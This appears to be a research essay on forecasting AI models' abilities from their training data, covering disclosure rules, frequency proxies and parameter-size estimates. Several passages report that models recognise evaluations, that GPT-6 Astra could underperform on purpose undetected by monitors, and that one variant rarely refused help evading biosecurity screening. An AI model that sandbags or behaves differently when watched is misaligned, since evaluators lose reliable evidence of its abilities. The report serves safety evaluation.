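A calibration is more useful the further it carries over to new settings. The method based on short word sequences carried over to new facts in models of the same size. The slope for UCE did not carry over from DCLM to FineWeb-Edu, even though both consist of English web pages and the models were the same size. A calibration based on pretrained models may also fail after post-training, which can teach a model to reason at length or use tools.

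Forecasts save the most work when they replace training rather than testing. For SMI, counting facts in the corpora took 15 days on 20 processors, while testing the models took about five days on eight graphics processors. Testing an existing model therefore takes little more effort than counting, and is much more accurate. A forecast is more useful when a developer has ten possible corpora and can afford to train a large model on only one. It can narrow the choice, but the developer still has to test the finished model to find out whether the calibration held.

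## Forecasting the abilities of frontier models whose training data is secret

Every method of predicting a model's scores from its training corpus requires measuring that corpus, but the developers of the strongest models keep theirs secret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes the model's training data as "diverse datasets" and gives no amounts. An outsider forecasting such a model's abilities has to estimate the size and contents of its training text.

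### Reasons to forecast

Testing a finished model is usually more accurate than forecasting its abilities, but it comes too late to change the training data. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the schedule for one outside evaluation of biological risks. The testers got access on October 26, 2026, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered their final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model four days later.

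Tests are also expensive to write. DeepSEA needed professional translators for 12 languages, and the world has about 7,000 languages. Most combinations of language and skill have no test.

A model may also recognize that someone is testing it. When OpenAI reran past coding tasks in a simulation, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, found such reasoning in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that the model's low rate of misbehavior in these tests was not substantial evidence either way. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the next version's system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

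These tests measured behavior rather than knowledge, and a model that recognizes a trivia quiz may still answer it normally. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could follow instructions to do badly on purpose without monitors detecting it. Someone testing for a dangerous skill would therefore want a second estimate that does not depend on the model's answers.

### What developers have to disclose

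The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage of training, including post-training. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. For synthetic data, they must identify the models that generated it. The fine for not complying can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

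This information is not enough to work out how much training data a model had in a particular skill or language. Developers give the total size of their text as one of three very broad ranges, and they don't have to disclose the mix of sources. A list that includes github.com would look the same whether the developer had collected every public Gleam project or none. A long list of Icelandic sites would show that the developer had collected Icelandic text, but not how much of it remained after filtering or how many times the model was trained on it.

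*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five public summaries by January 12, 2026, none of them from a major developer. The duty to publish them had applied since August 2025, but enforcement was not due to begin until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the number of data points, but they can give that number as a general range and do not have to report it for each language or subject.

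### Counting in someone else's corpus

Outsiders can get exact counts of training text only from open corpora, such as the Pile or Dolma, which was used to train several OLMo models. The tool infini-gram counts how often any sequence of words occurs in such a corpus, even one with trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace takes an OLMo model's answer and finds passages in the training text that match parts of it word for word. A match doesn't show that the model learned the answer from that passage.

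Merullo and colleagues built a tool that counts terms in the batches of text an OLMo model trained on, in their original order. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms took 900 processors about a day. The tool's counts of how often two terms appear together were slightly lower than those from an existing tool that searches whole documents, because training splits long documents and can separate terms that are far apart.

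An open corpus can substitute for a secret one if both draw on the same web. Kandpal and colleagues found that the ranking of facts by frequency was nearly the same in five text collections, so an outsider can often tell which of two facts is more common in a secret corpus. The number of mentions is much less certain, because it depends on the corpus's size, filtering and repetitions.

Other stand-ins are public counts of things that people write about, such as software repositories or scholarly papers. Li tested how well citations predict whether models recognize a computer scientist. On average, 7% of 140 models recognized researchers with fewer than 100 citations, and 59% recognized those with 10,000 or more. But citations and a related measure, the h-index, together explained only about 35% of the variation in recognition between researchers.

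Much of the rest seems to depend on who else writes about a person's work. At least 86% of models recognized researchers associated with very popular software or a dedicated Wikipedia page, compared with an average of 34% for others with similar citation counts. Tutorials and documentation repeat the name of a tool's author, while a paper's authors may appear only in reference lists. The public data also contains errors. Some researchers whom models seemed to overlook had few citations of their own, but the database had credited them with a namesake's papers from another field.

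For facts about places and institutions, visits to the English Wikipedia page were a better guide. In a subset of 78 questions, visits had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly, and the number of language editions added nothing. How well a proxy works may therefore depend on the kind of fact.

### Estimating frequency from inside the model

Many developers publish a model's parameters but not its training text. Merullo and colleagues tried to infer what such a model's training text contained from the model itself. Common pairs of terms, such as a singer and a band, tend to have linear representations, so the quality of the representation is a clue to how often the terms occurred.

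The team trained a statistical model on OLMo-7B, where they could count terms in the training corpus, and applied it to GPT-J as if that model's corpus, the Pile, were secret. The estimated count was within a factor of ten of the true one for 65% of terms, compared with 31% when always guessing the average and 42% when using only GPT-J's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to correct answers. When the team trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the estimate was within a factor of ten for 49% of terms, compared with 41% when guessing the average.

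Individual estimates can be far off. The method estimated 974,550 mentions of the constellation Boötes, but the true number was 2,817. For Princess Diana, who was mentioned 27,094 times, it estimated 5,826 mentions when it started from Prince William and 131 when it started from Prince Harry.

Forecasting factual knowledge requires knowing how often two items occur together in the training data, and the method estimated this little better than guessing the average would. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

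### Estimating size from rare facts

Most forecasting formulas also need the number of parameters, which the leading companies do not publish. Li's test of obscure facts offers a way to estimate it, because accuracy rises steadily with size. With N in billions, the published estimates correspond to

accuracy ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀ N

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so log₁₀ N is about 3.67 and N is about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion parameters.

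To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The estimate was within a factor of two of the true size for 72% of models. For a model of unknown size, the 90% range runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2, which for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. The true uncertainty is larger above a trillion parameters, where the fit uses only two open models.

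A five-point drop in accuracy halves the estimated parameter count, whatever the cause. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, which would mean a drop from 1.3 trillion parameters to 236 billion. Li attributes the lower score mainly to more frequent refusals to answer and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

Subtracting points for wrong answers also changes the size estimates for some companies' models by a factor of two or three. In an earlier version of the test that did this, every model scored near zero on the most obscure questions, which Li now considers an artifact of the penalty. The main alternative is to infer size from a model's speed and price. That method is uncertain by a factor of two or more because outsiders don't know what hardware the company uses, but Li acknowledges that its range of uncertainty is narrower than the factual test's.

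### What a count of pretraining text leaves out

Even an exact count would miss much of what makes a recent model capable. Li compared open models of the same size released at different times, using scores published by their developers for four standard tests:

| Test | Models | Gain per month at the same size, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.82 |
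| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's test of obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

At this rate, models of a given size gain about 24 points a year on difficult science questions and almost nothing on factual recall. Li's explanation is that better methods let a model reason with fewer parameters but can't reduce the number it needs to store facts. Newer models also train on different text, so the table does not separate the effect of better methods from that of better data.

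Comparisons between models with the same pretraining are more informative. NVIDIA made Nemotron-70B by giving Llama 3.1 70B further post-training. On Li's test, it scored like a model 7 times its size, while Meta's own versions scored like models 3.5 to 4.2 times their size. The difference is about 4 or 5 points of accuracy on Li's scale. The extra training may have taught Nemotron-70B to guess more often or to recall more of what it had stored.

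Reasoning before answering added an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, but the effect ranged from a loss of 11.0 points to a gain of 17.3. It helped most with moderately obscure facts and not at all with the most obscure. Tools can matter far more. GPT-5.4 solved 319 problems in rare programming languages when it had a workspace, up from 16 without one.

Counts of public web pages miss synthetic text, which the K2 team used in large amounts for pretraining. If a developer generates and trains on a thousand rewordings of a page about a rare language, the count will include only the original.

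### A worked forecast

These gaps matter least for recalling facts without tools, so that is a sensible place to start. Smith and colleagues studied one such task, listing ten real scholarly references on a topic from memory. The task is clearly defined, the number of papers on the topic is public, and a formula has already been fitted to open models.

Consider a model with 4.7 trillion parameters, Li's estimate for GPT-5.5, and a topic with 32 papers. The formula gives

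1.48 × 3.67 + 0.46 × 1.51 − 5.19 ≈ 0.94

which corresponds to a quality score of 0.72. If the size could be anywhere from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, the score could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.84. An error of a factor of ten in the number of papers would matter less, giving a range of 0.62 to 0.80. The formula may also fail at this size. It overestimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on this topic by 0.13, and another error like that would extend the lower end of the range to about 0.42.

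A single test result can replace the estimate of size. In this formula, the number of parameters raises the log-odds of every topic by the same amount, so the difference between two topics depends only on their numbers of papers. Climate change has about 1.2 million papers, so its odds should be higher than those of the rare topic by a factor of

e^(0.46 × log₁₀(1,200,000/32)) ≈ 8.2

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change, which is odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 8.2 gives odds of 1.1 to 1, or a score of 0.52 on the rare topic. This is still too high, but closer to the actual 0.43 than the 0.56 the formula predicted from size. In the same way, an outsider could test a secret model on a few common topics and forecast its scores on hundreds of rare ones.

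The forecaster should publish the prompt, the topics, the scoring rule and the forecast range before anyone tests the model. Otherwise it is too easy to pick a count that fits the results afterward. The forecast should also be compared with a simple baseline, such as assuming that a new model will score the same as its predecessor. If the baseline is more accurate, counting the training data did not improve the forecast. Testing many topics helps less than it seems to, because a wrong estimate of the training data's size shifts all the forecasts in the same direction.

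### What a developer could do better

Unlike an outsider, a developer with full access knows the model's size and which tasks it was trained on in post-training. The developer can also count the documents in the training data, including synthetic ones and repeats, and can fit the formula to smaller models trained on the same text, which avoids assuming that a calibration from one corpus holds for another. It could give its forecast to an outside auditor before training ends, without revealing the corpus.

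### As a cross-check on tests

Such forecasts are most useful when they disagree with test results. If a model does much worse than its training text suggests, it may be refusing to answer or underperforming on purpose. If it does much better, the test questions may have been in its training data. For example, when Claude Opus scores fell, the estimated size of a newer model was low. That model was unlikely to have lost most of the knowledge of earlier models in its family, so the measurement was probably at fault, and the refusal rates could explain why.

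The wide ranges limit this use. If the forecast is 0.42 to 0.84, a model could hide much of its ability and still score within the range. A low forecast is also weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, because the model may have practiced it in post-training or may be able to look up what it needs.

Some of what testers look for, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, does not depend on its knowledge, so counting the biology papers in its training data would not reveal it. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request.
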